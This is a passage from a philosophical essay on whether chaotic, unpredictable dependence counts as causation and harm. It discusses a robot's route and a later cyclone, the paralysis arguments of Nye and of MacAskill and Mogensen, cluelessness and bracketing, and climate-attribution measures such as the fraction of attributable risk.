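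This reasoning takes the cyclone as given for Mill Street and uses odds only for Canal Street, which may look like a trick. Park replies that a counterfactual is about how things would have differed from what actually happened, and we already know what happened. But he rejects the same mixture as a measure of probability-raising. Given every exact detail, a smoker who never gets lung cancer had a 100% chance of avoiding it. If he hadn't smoked, his chance, estimated from that rough description alone, would have been slightly lower, so by this measure smoking protected him. A fair comparison of probabilities has to describe both alternatives equally roughly, and then the probability of a cyclone is the same for both streets.

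### A sneeze that could not have mattered

Two events can be probabilistically independent for different reasons. In another of Park's examples, John sneezes in London just before a tornado touches down in Texas. If everything else had been exactly the same, the tornado would have come whether he sneezed loudly, softly or not at all. Its probability is 1 with or without the sneeze, because no change to the sneeze could make a difference.

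The probability of the tornado is close to zero with or without a flap a month earlier. A great many tiny changes to the flap would affect whether the tornado occurs, but neither flapping nor staying still makes it more likely. Someone who knows only that an action left the probability of an event unchanged can't tell whether the case is like the flap or like the sneeze. People who say that an action had nothing to do with an accident usually mean a case like the sneeze. The robot's trip did have something to do with the cyclone, though nobody could have used or predicted the connection.

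Hypersensitive dependence can appear within one spin of a roulette wheel, not only over months. Van Aken points out in *Chaos and cause* that an air conditioner or people moving around the table can affect where the ball lands. If a guest walks past and the ball stops on 17, it would probably have stopped on another number had she stayed in her seat (a 36 in 37 chance on a wheel with 37 numbers). But walking past roulette tables does not make 17 come up more often.

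### What the main theories imply

David Lewis proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if a chain of counterfactual dependence connects them, and the chain may have a single link. Read strictly, his theory requires that the cyclone be missing from *all* the most similar worlds in which the robot takes Canal Street. The cyclone occurs in a few of them, so on this reading the trip did not cause it, but by the same reasoning hardly anything causes anything. Park considers two repairs. One accepts a counterfactual when its consequence is highly probable, which means that the trip caused the cyclone. The other follows Stalnaker in assuming a single most similar world. That world very probably has no cyclone, so the trip very probably caused it. Either repair gives much the same result for countless other small events that morning.

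In 2000 Lewis proposed a theory based on influence, in which one event influences another if changing whether, when or how the first occurs would substantially change whether, when or how the second occurs. He compared this to wiggling one part of a complicated machine to see which other parts move. Small changes to the robot's path would change all of the next season's weather, so on this theory the trip influenced the cyclone and every other storm that season. But Park notes that the changes in the weather would follow no pattern. Over many small changes to the path, the cyclone would appear about as often as its ordinary probability suggests.

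Theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects imply the reverse. In the standard version, A causes B if

P(B | A and K) > P(B | not A and K),

where K stands for background conditions. Even if K includes the exact state of everything except the robot, the two sides are practically equal, so the choice of street did not cause the cyclone. At most, the robot's exact path caused it, in combination with the exact state of the rest of the atmosphere. Park objects that this treats the flap just like the sneeze, although it is far less obvious that the flap is not a cause.

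Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, philosophers from the 1970s until the early 2000s used counterfactuals to analyse claims about particular events, and usually used probabilities to analyse general claims such as "smoking causes cancer". The dispute here is about whether this particular trip down Mill Street caused this particular cyclone. The general claim that such trips cause cyclones is false, since a city that sent all its robots that way would see no more cyclones than before.

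### How easily the connection could have failed

James Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) examines how well a causal connection would survive small changes in the surrounding circumstances. Its main example comes from Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The person who would otherwise have got the job goes elsewhere and displaces someone else, and so on. People end up in different cities, marry different partners and have different children. Those children eventually die, and they would not have died without the letter, because they would never have existed. On Lewis's theory, the letter caused their deaths. Woodward reports that every audience laughed when he presented this claim.

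Let N be one of these people. "If Lewis writes the letter, N dies" is a fragile statement, because it would have been false if N's great-grandfather had spent a little less time in the bar where he met N's great-grandmother. "If Lewis does not write the letter, N does not die" would hold in almost any circumstances. Woodward argues that a causal claim seems odd mainly when the statement that runs from the cause to the effect is fragile. "If the victim is shot through the heart at close range, the victim dies" is robust, because it would hold in nearly any circumstances.

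The robot's trip is like the letter. "If the robot takes Mill Street, the woman drowns" would have been false if a pigeon had taken off a second later, but "if it takes Canal Street, she survives the year" would have been true almost regardless of such details. Lewis suggested that killing someone means causing their death through a robust connection. By that standard, the robot did not kill her, even if it caused her death.

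Woodward does not decide whether very sensitive connections are really causal. He thinks causal claims differ by degree, and that whether a claim would still hold under a given change is an objective matter, although our interests partly determine which changes we consider.

However, sensitivity cannot replace probability as a test. In another of Woodward's examples, someone fails to send $10 to a famine charity, and a particular person starves who would have lived if the money had come. This connection is also sensitive, because a slightly less corrupt dictator or a working road might have saved the person anyway, but donations can still make starvation less likely. Similarly, if the robot takes the route past the school and hits a child, the death may depend on the child having dropped a ball at that moment, but the route still raised the risk. A rule that excused every sensitive connection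 would excuse many ordinary risks as well as the storm.

### Whether a chain of short steps helps

If dependence and a physical connection are enough for causation, trivial actions cause far more than storms. Schwitzgebel and Barandes (2024), in *The Weirdness of the World*, argue that almost everything we do causes almost every type of future event. Raising a hand deflects light and air, and some of the deflected particles escape into space. Each escaped particle eventually disturbs something else, which sends out another particle on a different course, and so on. Some of these chains may die out, but Schwitzgebel and Barandes think at least one should continue for ever, since each disturbance can start many more.

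One argument assumes that the universe is infinite and will continue forever, that after the present stars burn out chance fluctuations will keep producing galaxies like ours at a rate that does not keep falling, and that the ripples from our actions will keep reaching them. On these assumptions, the opportunities are endless, so any type of event smaller than a galaxy will eventually result from a ripple if its chance of doing so is above zero. For example, a particle from a raised hand will one day set off an alert at a radio telescope, and a scientist will postpone a hike on which she would have died. Another scientist will die because of a similar chance event.

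Schwitzgebel and Barandes consider these assumptions speculative but also the most straightforward reading of current physics. Readers of an earlier version, Schwitzgebel's blog post *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (2021), objected that infinite time does not guarantee that everything possible happens. Schwitzgebel agreed that the argument needed more assumptions than he had stated. The robot's case does not depend on this cosmology, because the Earth's atmosphere can connect a trip to a cyclone within weeks.

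Schwitzgebel and Barandes rely on an unbroken chain of physical processes between the raised hand and each later event. Such a chain might also help someone who thinks causes raise the probability of their effects but still wants to say the robot caused the cyclone. Perhaps the trip made a certain eddy more likely, the eddy made a certain gust more likely, and so on up to the cyclone. Park accepts that such a chain exists if we describe the atmosphere finely enough to include the small differences the trip left behind. Each state of the air then makes the next one highly probable.

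But even when each event in a chain strongly affects the next, the first can barely affect the last. In a simple weather model, every day is either wet or dry, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of being like today. The chance of rain tomorrow is 90% if today is wet and 10% if today is dry, a difference of 80 percentage points. After n days, the difference shrinks to 0.8ⁿ. After thirty days, the chance of rain is 50.06% if the first day was wet and 49.94% if it was dry.

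Park adds that the causal chain behind a storm is not repeatable. If the atmosphere returned to the same macro-state, differences too small to appear in the macro-state would soon send it on another course. Such small differences also limit how far back a storm can be explained. A meteorologist can explain a tornado by a large difference in temperature between higher and lower air, and explain that difference by dense cloud and warm air from the Gulf of Mexico. Each step further back requires a finer description of the past, and eventually it describes nothing a meteorologist could observe.

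Breaking a strange causal claim into steps can make it believable. In one of Woodward's examples, Suzy scratches her nose and a bottle shatters. We can believe that the scratch caused the shattering once we learn that Billy had promised to throw a rock at the bottle if she scratched, because people usually keep such promises and rocks usually break bottles. For the robot, the steps would have to include the exact positions of countless eddies, and a small change to any of them could lead to a different storm. Woodward also doubts that causation always passes along a chain, so even if each step caused the next, the robot's action might not have caused the storm.

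### Causes as means of control

A different approach starts from what we use the idea of causation for. Woodward has argued elsewhere for interventionism, the view that a relationship is causal only if it would continue to hold when someone intervenes to change the cause. This view explains why robust connections matter to us. For example, a murderer who knows little about the victim's health would do better with a poison that works on almost anyone than with one that works only in special circumstances, even if the second would be deadlier there.

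By this standard the robot's choice of street is useless for preventing cyclones, because it doesn't change their probability. Choosing the robot's exact path might work in principle, but a person would have to control that path perfectly and know the exact state of everything else. Park cites a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry that if two oxygen atoms collided repeatedly in a closed container, the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably shift the position of their 56th collision. Anyone trying to steer a storm by choosing an exact path would have to allow for influences like that.

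Van Aken concludes that whether a butterfly causes a storm depends on perspective. In physics, nearly everything in a storm's past contributes to it, including the butterfly. For people who want to change what happens, causes are "handles" they can use to do so, and the butterfly isn't one. If Suzy sprays a fire with a hose while Sam prays for it to go out, both disturb the flames slightly, but only Suzy's action makes a difference in the sense that matters to us.

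This is persuasive as an account of what we should pay attention to. But Van Aken also dismisses as absurd the idea that he would not have fallen ill if a butterfly had stayed on its flower. Park's argument implies that this idea may well be true if the illness was unlikely enough, even though it is useless for avoiding illness.

Park concludes that there is no correct answer to whether the flap causes the tornado. People use "cause" both for plain counterfactual dependence and for dependence that is also predictable. In ordinary life the dependence we find is usually predictable, because we discover causes by noticing patterns and then testing whether we can exploit them. Our use of the word therefore never had to settle which meaning is right, and it has no definite application when dependence is unpredictable. Park compares this to quantum entanglement, where several ideas that belong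 to our everyday concept of causation also fail to coincide. He would rather leave the concept as it is than stipulate one meaning, and he doubts that we could change the concept much anyway.

Schwitzgebel similarly prefers to use the word "cause" broadly. When a reader of his post argued that so diluted a signal was only noise and should not count as causation, he replied that without the signal the scientist would have died, and that whether to call this causation is a question of terminology. But even on the broad use, Schwitzgebel and Barandes think it would be bizarre to give anyone credit or blame for such remote effects. If we tried to add up these effects, every action would have infinitely good and infinitely bad consequences, and the total would be undefined.

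### What this means for definitions of harm

Any definition of harm that uses the word "cause" is open to the same disagreement. Beckers and his coauthors say an action harms someone only if it causes the bad outcome. The robot's choice of street strictly harmed the drowned woman if causation is dependence, but not if a cause must raise the probability of its effect. If Park is right, neither verdict is correct until someone decides which meaning of "cause" to use, and an engineer who designs an AI system to avoid causing deaths has to make that decision.

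Requiring a cause to raise the probability of its effect clears the robot, but a crude version of this test also clears actions that do cause harm. Treatment 2, the drug that cures 80% of patients and kills the rest, lowers the average patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, so by the crude test it does not cause even the deaths of the patients it kills. The background conditions K can correct this. Suppose the drug kills only patients with a certain allergy, half of whom would have recovered untreated. For them it raises the risk of death from 50% to 100%, so it does cause their deaths. A doctor could test for the allergy before prescribing the drug, but no test of the coast, the season or the air that morning could have shown that Mill Street was more dangerous for the woman than Canal Street.

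## Whether a duty not to harm would forbid almost every action

Suppose the robot's trip did harm the drowned woman. The trip also saved about as many people as it killed, so this harm would hardly matter if benefits to some people could make up for harms to others. But most people don't think about killing and saving in this way. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give her organs to five people who would die without them. A constraint against harming is a rule that equal or slightly larger benefits to others do not justify harming someone. Together with the simple definition of harm, such a constraint seems to forbid the robot's trip and nearly everything else anyone does.

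### Nye's argument from the butterfly effect

Nye (2014), in *Chaos and Constraints*, used this thought to argue against all such constraints. Whatever people do to stay alive, some of their actions will have large remote effects. Even a hermit who only tends a garden makes millions of small movements over a lifetime. Some of the effects will kill people and others will save lives, and there is no reason to expect more of one than of the other. The lives saved could therefore justify the deaths only if each life saved made up for one death. The constraint denies this, so some of the deaths remain unjustified.

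The hermit might object that gardening also saves their own life. Nye answers that if it is wrong to take one person's organs to save two others, it is still wrong when the person taking them is one of the two. Likewise, nobody may kill a number of strangers to save themselves and an equal number of others, so the constraint would require all of us to let ourselves die.

Other philosophers had already argued that an *absolute* ban on killing innocent people leads to paralysis, because almost any action carries some risk of killing someone. A defender of the ban could reply that it applies only when the probability of killing someone is above a certain threshold. Nye argues against a milder constraint, which would allow killing one person to save billions. A threshold doesn't avoid the problem here, since a lifetime of actions is almost certain to lead to deaths somewhere.

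Nye concludes that there are no constraints against harming, since such constraints would require us to let ourselves die. People often complain that morality becomes too demanding if letting someone die is as bad as killing them, but Nye argues that it becomes too demanding if killing is worse.

Nye rejects the defence that the constraint covers only harm the agent intends. Suppose you can save five dying patients either by taking one healthy person's organs or by fetching medicine, which requires running over four people trapped on the road. You would intend the harm to the organ donor, but the four deaths would only be a side effect. A constraint against only intended harm would therefore favour killing four people over killing one, which Nye calls "preposterously narcissistic".

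Two similar cases concern harm that is distant or has unknown victims. In one, you can reach five drowning people by either of two roads. The first crosses a platform that will crush one person. The second crosses a platform that sets off a contraption with hundreds of moving parts, which eventually crushes four. In the other, you can stop a dictator from shooting five people by shooting one person yourself, or by pressing a button that sends killer robots after four people picked from a list of everyone in the world. It would be absurd to prefer four deaths to one because the chain of causes is longer or because nobody knows the victims' names.

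These cases are convincing about intention, distance and anonymity, but in each of them the agent's choice makes some people more likely to die. If the list has eight billion names, pressing the button raises each person's risk by one in two billion, which adds up to four deaths. The robot's trip raises no one's risk. A constraint that applied only to actions that raise someone's risk would forbid pressing the button and allow the trip, and none of Nye's cases counts against such a constraint.

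### The drive to the supermarket

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) reach a similar conclusion by considering human reproduction. Someone drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilizes the egg. A different child is then born, and nothing that child does, including having children, would have happened without the drive.

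They estimate that an action has probably altered a conception if it changes 700,000 days of people's lives in any way, assuming that each person produces one child in a lifetime. This figure does not fit the assumption. A lifetime of 77 years has about 28,000 days, so there should be one conception for every 28,000 days lived. A drive that changes the day of 100 people would then have about a 1 in 280 chance of altering a conception that day, rather than the 1 in 7,000 implied by their figure. The correction helps their argument. They also point out that small changes to someone's day probably carry over into later days, so a lasting change to a single life may be enough to alter a conception.

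Ordinary accident rates imply that the drive leads to later deaths. An American motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. As the number of people who exist because of the drive grows, so does the number of fatal accidents involving them. The people who would have existed in their place would have been involved in about as many. MacAskill and Mogensen think the deaths caused and prevented by one drive could each run into the thousands or even millions.

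MacAskill and Mogensen address their argument to non-consequentialists, who believe that the morality of an action depends on more than how good its consequences are. To show what non-consequentialists should say about the drive, MacAskill and Mogensen describe a sealed box containing two enchanted dice, the Dice of Fortuna. Shaking the box earns you a dollar. If the total is below average, the dice save someone's life; otherwise, they kill someone. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to shake the box, since neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing. MacAskill and Mogensen consider the drive closely analogous to shaking the box.

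The argument relies on two asymmetries. The first is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This alone doesn't explain a case devised by the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which you can reach five drowning people only by driving over someone on the path. Driving on would do harm, but it would also actively save the five. To explain why it is wrong, we need a second asymmetry, which is that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for giving others benefits of the same size.

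MacAskill and Mogensen reject a third asymmetry, in which producing a benefit would count for more than allowing one. For example, you should let someone else use the only dose of a drug to save five people rather than use it yourself to save one.

Some invented numbers show how these principles lead to paralysis. Suppose that *n* people die and *n* people are saved in the long run whatever you do, and that doing harm counts five times as much as allowing it or as providing a benefit of the same size. If you drive, you cause the deaths and rescues, and the total is *n* − 5*n* = −4*n*. If you sit still, you only allow them, and the total is *n* − *n* = 0. Once *n* is in the thousands, no ordinary benefit of the drive can outweigh that difference. Even saving a child's life would not be enough, since the child's own actions and descendants would add to *n*. Shutting yourself away in a bunker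 would not avoid the problem, because you would first have to travel there and stock it.

### Whether chaos matters to the argument

In a footnote, MacAskill and Mogensen say of Nye's version that "chaos theory is a red herring in this debate". Their reasons are that non-chaotic systems can also depend sensitively on their starting point, and that chaotic systems keep a large-scale order that can make them more robust to small disturbances than linear systems are.

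They are right that the argument does not depend on the weather. Conceptions would change even if Pielke were correct that small movements of air die out. Their first reason is also sound. Two bank accounts that start a cent apart and earn compound interest drift ever further apart without being chaotic. But their second reason concerns the statistics of a system. Large-scale order explains why the climate stays the same after a small disturbance, but different people still drown. This order makes the effects of an action less serious only if the probability of deaths matters and the identity of the victims does not. Anyone who holds that view already has no reason to fear that a duty not to harm would forbid almost every action.

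MacAskill and Mogensen assume that remote harms and benefits balance, and their only argument is that we have no reason to expect more of either. Chaotic mixing also provides a physical reason for the assumption, at least for the weather, because it leaves the probability of any given storm death practically unchanged.

### Whether remote harms count at all

The philosopher James Lenman holds that we should normally disregard effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee, much as courts often limit liability to foreseeable harm. But "unforeseeable" is hard to define. If it means less probable than some fixed threshold, say one in a million, we could ignore a button with a slightly smaller chance than that of killing one person. But surely we could not ignore the button if it had the same chance of killing a million people. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that whether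 a risk matters depends on both its probability and how bad the outcome would be, and their argument already allows for both.

Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that the remote deaths are foreseeable in one sense. We can't know who will die or how, but we can be almost sure that somebody will. If you pour a chemical into a well knowing only that it will turn poisonous someday, your ignorance of the date and the victims is no excuse.

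Another reply is that people are not responsible for harm that comes about through someone else's free choices. The driver who buys milk does not make a motorist careless a century later. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader who can sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator's soldiers would do the killing and the dictator would otherwise buy from someone else. The reply also would not cover the storm, since no one else's choice led to the woman's drowning.

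You can be responsible for a death even if a long and tangled chain of causes connects it to your action. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. All you know is that if you press the button on top, a person in the front row will die. By pressing it, you would clearly be killing that person, however complicated the machinery. Such a long chain may still seem bound to contain a link that breaks responsibility, and some theories of doing harm do set conditions that every link must meet, but the example shows that complexity alone is not enough.

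In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell considers David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints could apply only to harm that we intend or use as a means. Someone who buys milk doesn't intend any road death that the trip might cause in the next century. Chappell notes, however, that most non-consequentialists also want to forbid running over one person on the way to saving five, even though this harm isn't intended. He suspects that their intuitions mostly follow how vivid the harm is, since we see the person on the road but not the distant victims. He argues that if vividness is a poor reason to count one harm more than another, constraints against vivid harms may have no better basis than constraints against remote ones.

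### Actions that raise nobody's risk

A more promising reply appeals to people's prospects at the time of the action. The drive makes nobody's prospects worse, since it is as likely to save any given person as to kill them, and it makes the driver's own prospects slightly better. Economists call such a choice *ex ante* (beforehand) Pareto superior. It may be permissible because the driver could justify it to everyone in advance.

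MacAskill and Mogensen reject this because of a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to get a larger number of patients to hospital. Everyone in the town is as likely as anyone else to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chance of survival. Yet buying it seems wrong, apparently for the same reason that driving over one person to save five is wrong.

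Unruh defends a version of the reply that can handle this case. She imagines a loose rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, likely to fall soon. Ann replaces it with an identical rock that is just as likely to fall, but probably at a different moment. If the new rock kills a driver, Ann has done harm, though the old one might have killed a different driver. But the drivers were in just as much danger before she replaced the rock. Putting a rock on an empty rail would be far worse. Unruh argues that our everyday actions are like replacing the rock, and that the reason against doing harm is much weaker when nobody's risk goes up. Her later article *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) explores the view that in such cases doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it, so people have no special reason to avoid acting.

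The ambulance is different because it raises the risk of one particular harm, being run over by an ambulance, and makes up for this by improving the chance of reaching hospital. In Unruh's view, the constraint applies to any increase in the risk of a particular harm, even if something else compensates for it. But the town could buy another ordinary ambulance and train its drivers so well that ambulances cause no more accidents than before.

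This distinction depends on how finely we divide harms into kinds. If "dying in traffic" is one kind, the special ambulance may pass the test after all. The robot's trip passes however finely we divide them, because of mixing. The Dice of Fortuna fail the test because no one is in danger from the dice until somebody shakes the box, which makes them a poor model of a drive to the supermarket.

*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point with an example in which you cut off a bank robber in traffic, so he arrives a few minutes late and the robbery goes differently. That particular robbery would not have happened without you, but you have not harmed its victims. This case is easier than the storm, because the same bank would have been robbed anyway, whereas the storm kills different people. A reader's comment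 on the critique gives an example closer to the storm. When people say that carbon emissions caused floods in Lisbon, they mean that emissions made such floods more likely, not the true but useless claim that the rain would have fallen differently under any other history of the world.

The arms trader is the hardest case for Unruh's view. If the dictator will buy the same weapons elsewhere, selling them raises nobody's risk, yet it still seems wrong. She could say that the trader knowingly takes part in someone else's plan to murder, which is wrong for reasons other than the risk, whereas the robot takes part in nobody's plan. This seems a reasonable answer, but it means that probability cannot be all that matters in judging harmful actions.

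### Victims who would not otherwise exist

On the counterfactual comparative account, the drive can't harm someone who would never have existed without it, since that person would not otherwise have been better off. As the drive changes who is conceived, fewer and fewer people would have existed either way, so the number of possible victims seems limited. This reasoning applies what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem.

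MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many non-consequentialists reject the comparative account anyway. They also expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected by the drive owes their existence to it. That estimate is probably too long if the weather is sensitive to small disturbances, because the drive would then change the weather everywhere within months, and with it the timing of almost every later conception. After little more than a century, hardly anyone alive would have existed without the drive. Even so, there would be billions of possible victims, including everyone alive today. The woman who drowned a few months after the robot's trip, for example, would certainly have existed anyway.

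The critique on the Effective Altruism Forum draws a parallel with having children, which also leads to countless later harms and benefits. Most non-consequentialists who have thought about it consider having children permissible, so the critique's argument is that they cannot believe in an asymmetry between harming and benefiting strong enough to produce paralysis. This shows only that they would reject the conclusion, as almost everyone does, and leaves open which premise is false. MacAskill and Mogensen could add having children to the list of things that constraints absurdly forbid.

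### Whether sitting still would help

Someone who sits motionless at home also changes the future. Friends come to check on them, and other shoppers find a shorter queue. If causing the deaths that result from these changes also counts as *doing* harm, the argument is no reason to prefer sitting still.

Staying still can amount to doing harm. In a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone, who will suffocate unless you move. But in another case, Henry lies motionless in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit. The dust sets off an explosion that kills Bill, yet it sounds wrong to say that Henry killed him. MacAskill and Mogensen think most cases of stillness are like Henry's, though they are not sure what makes the earthquake case different. They add that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it probably requires something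 nearly as unattractive, such as never planning anything and giving in to every impulse.

Under Bennett's own theory, if you sit still, you make the whole resulting future happen, because almost any movement would have led to a different one. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that you don't necessarily make each event in that future happen. A particular birth, for example, might also have occurred after most of the other things you could have done. Their reply is doubtful for rare events, such as a particular death in a storm, because almost none of the alternatives would have led to them.

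The idea of doing *as little as possible* also has a problem. By the earlier calculation, a sneeze "kills" as many people in storms as a journey does, and a second departure from the baseline adds almost nothing to the total, so halving one's activity would spare nobody. Nye compares all of a person's life-sustaining actions with none of them, and supposes that lying still would lead to far fewer deaths. But if breathing counts as doing something, one breath changes as much as a lifetime of errands. Only perfect stillness could reduce the deaths, and only if breath and body heat don't count as things we do.

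### A duty to improve the long-run future

MacAskill and Mogensen think non-consequentialists have one good way to avoid the conclusion that almost every action is forbidden. Their argument compares an action's short-term benefits with its long-term harms, so it doesn't apply to actions that also aim at long-term benefits, such as making human extinction less likely. They cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Benefits that large could outweigh the harms even if harms count for more than benefits.

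The result is a very demanding morality, in which "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". Consequentialists face the same demand if they think that adding happy lives makes the world better, so non-consequentialists could no longer reject consequentialism as too demanding. MacAskill and Mogensen do not mind this, since they never found that objection convincing.

Whether the way out works depends on who counts as a victim. Suppose again that harms count five times as much as benefits, and that one person in a hundred dies in an accident. If only the eight billion people now alive can be victims, any action replaces about 80 million accident deaths with as many others, which counts as a net loss of 320 million lives. On Bostrom's estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by a little over three millionths of a percentage point would make up for this. But if everyone who will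 ever live can be a victim, the harms grow with the size of the future as fast as the benefits do. An action would then have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 4 percentage points, which almost nobody could do. (This assumes that being born in someone else's place is not itself a benefit.) So the way out may not work for those who reject the comparative account, as MacAskill and Mogensen say many non-consequentialists do.

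The forum critique also objects that anything that makes a long human future more likely makes futures with vast suffering more likely too. If causing harm counts for much more than providing benefits, even a small increase in that risk could make the action impermissible. MacAskill and Mogensen's own example of the button that might kill a million people supports this objection, because it shows that very large harms matter even at low probabilities.

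### The milder problem of cluelessness

People who weigh harms and benefits equally can avoid paralysis, because the expected deaths and rescues cancel out. But the actual consequences of an action may be very good or very bad, and they cannot tell which. Lenman raised this as an objection to consequentialism in 2000. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his reasoning that many of our most important actions affect who will exist, and that a great many trivial ones help bring such actions about. The consequences we can foresee are then "a drop in the ocean". If the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we seem to have no idea what we ought to do.

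Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts part of this. Helping an old lady across the road causes delays that change who is born, so the effects do not fade with time. We also can't expect the good and bad effects to cancel exactly. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit at random, the total after a million effects is typically about 800 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

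But Greaves argues that we can still compare *expected* consequences. Moving a hand might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh, but it is equally plausible that keeping it still would. The same is true of any other disaster, so these possibilities don't affect which option has the higher expected value. The comparison then depends only on the foreseeable effects, and helping the old lady is better.

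Lenman objects that this relies on a principle of indifference, which says that possibilities are equally likely if we have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle contradicts itself if applied without limits. If you know nothing about the colour of a book, the probability that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, but much lower if you list every colour. Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must still be correct, since doctors rely on something like it to interpret medical trials, and that the hand is a clear case where it applies. For the weather, mixing supports the same conclusion without appealing to ignorance.

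*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, also holds that large invisible stakes leave ordinary judgements of expected value intact. It adds that what fundamentally matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably track it.

Greaves calls cases like the hand "simple" cluelessness and considers them harmless. She is more worried about "complex" cluelessness, in which we have reasons to expect one option to have better long-term effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which also affects the size of the population, directly and through later birth rates. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments do not mirror each other as the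 two stories about the hand do, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

The distinction between simple and complex cluelessness matches the one between changing which events occur and changing how probable they are. Moving a hand changes which hurricanes form but not how probable hurricanes are. Distributing nets does change the probabilities of later events, and we do not know whether that change is good or bad overall. Greaves tentatively suggests representing complex cluelessness by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Distributing the nets is better in expectation under some of these assignments but not under others.

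### Setting aside what we are clueless about

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) builds on this model to defend a common-sense response, which is to ignore the consequences about which we are clueless. It proposes two ways of doing so. In *bottom-up* bracketing, we set aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better, then add up the effects on everyone else. In *top-down* bracketing, we look for the largest groups of people for whom, taken together, one option is clearly better, and base the decision on them. For the bed nets, we might set aside people in the distant future and count the children whom the nets protect. The paper concludes that bracketing favours helping people in the near term over trying to shape the far future, the opposite of MacAskill and Mogensen's advice.

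Bottom-up bracketing can recommend an option that is worse whatever happens. Suppose that the world is in one of two states and we have no idea how likely each is. Compared with option B, option A has these effects:

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −2 |
| Ben | −2 | +3 |
| Cleo | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.5 |

It is unclear whether A is better than B for Ana, and the same is true for Ben, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside. That leaves only Cleo, who is better off with B, so bottom-up bracketing favors B even though A is better overall in both states. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake because it can consider all three people together.

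Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone with such preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues regard this as the main objection, and reply that a natural way of extending bracketing to sequences of choices avoids such losses. A commenter on the forum post about *Bracketing Cluelessness* worried that people who bracket may learn less about long-term effects than people who make guesses and find out how they turn out. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) nevertheless defends the bottom-up version as a response centred on individual people.

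Bottom-up bracketing also has difficulty with people who do not exist yet. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if we choose A and will never exist if we choose B. If never existing counts as zero wellbeing for her, A is clearly better for Alice, so she stays in the calculation. Even small actions change who is born, so almost everyone in the far future would, like Alice, exist under only one of the two options. Bottom-up bracketing would then keep most of the people it was supposed to set aside, and we would still be uncertain which option is better overall.

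## Counting an action's effect as a change in probability

Bracketing sets aside the people about whom we are clueless. Mixing allows something simpler, which is to count an action's effect only as a change in probability. The *probability shift* of an outcome is

P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | baseline),

where both alternatives are described equally roughly, as Park's fair comparison requires. For the drowned woman, both terms are one in a million. The shift is practically zero, even though her death very probably depended on the robot's choice of street.

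Real hazards still count under this measure. The route past the school adds one chance in a thousand of killing a child, so its shift is 0.001 deaths, while the shift for the two quiet streets is zero. The storm-warning service, which a cautious system would have refused to set up, now counts as five fewer deaths and no additional ones. The calculation doesn't require knowing what would otherwise have happened to any particular person, and experiments can estimate the shift, since a positive shift equals Tian and Pearl's lower bound.

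### How climate scientists attribute a heatwave

Climate scientists faced the robot's problem on a larger scale when people began asking whether greenhouse gases had caused particular disasters. These gases affect the air everywhere, so practically none of the storms and heatwaves of recent decades would have come on the same days without them. Because the same is true of mild afternoons, climate scientists ask instead how much more likely emissions made a given kind of disaster.

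The usual method compares two ensembles. One simulates the world as it is, and the other simulates a world without some outside influence on the climate, such as human emissions. If the event occurs with probability p₁ in the actual world and p₀ in the alternative one, the *fraction of attributable risk* is

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁.

The fraction of attributable risk is 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₀ is the probability of the harm without the action and p₁ is the probability with it. If warming triples the risk of a flood, the fraction is two thirds. For the robot and the cyclone, p₀ and p₁ are practically equal, so the fraction is close to zero.

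Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, connected this fraction to three probabilities of causation. The probability of necessary causation, PN, is the chance that the event would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficient causation, PS, is the chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred. PNS is the chance that the event would occur with the cause and not without it. Under two assumptions, these are

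PN = 1 − p₀/p₁,

PS = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀),

PNS = p₁ − p₀.

PN is then the same number as the fraction of attributable risk, and PNS is the probability shift.

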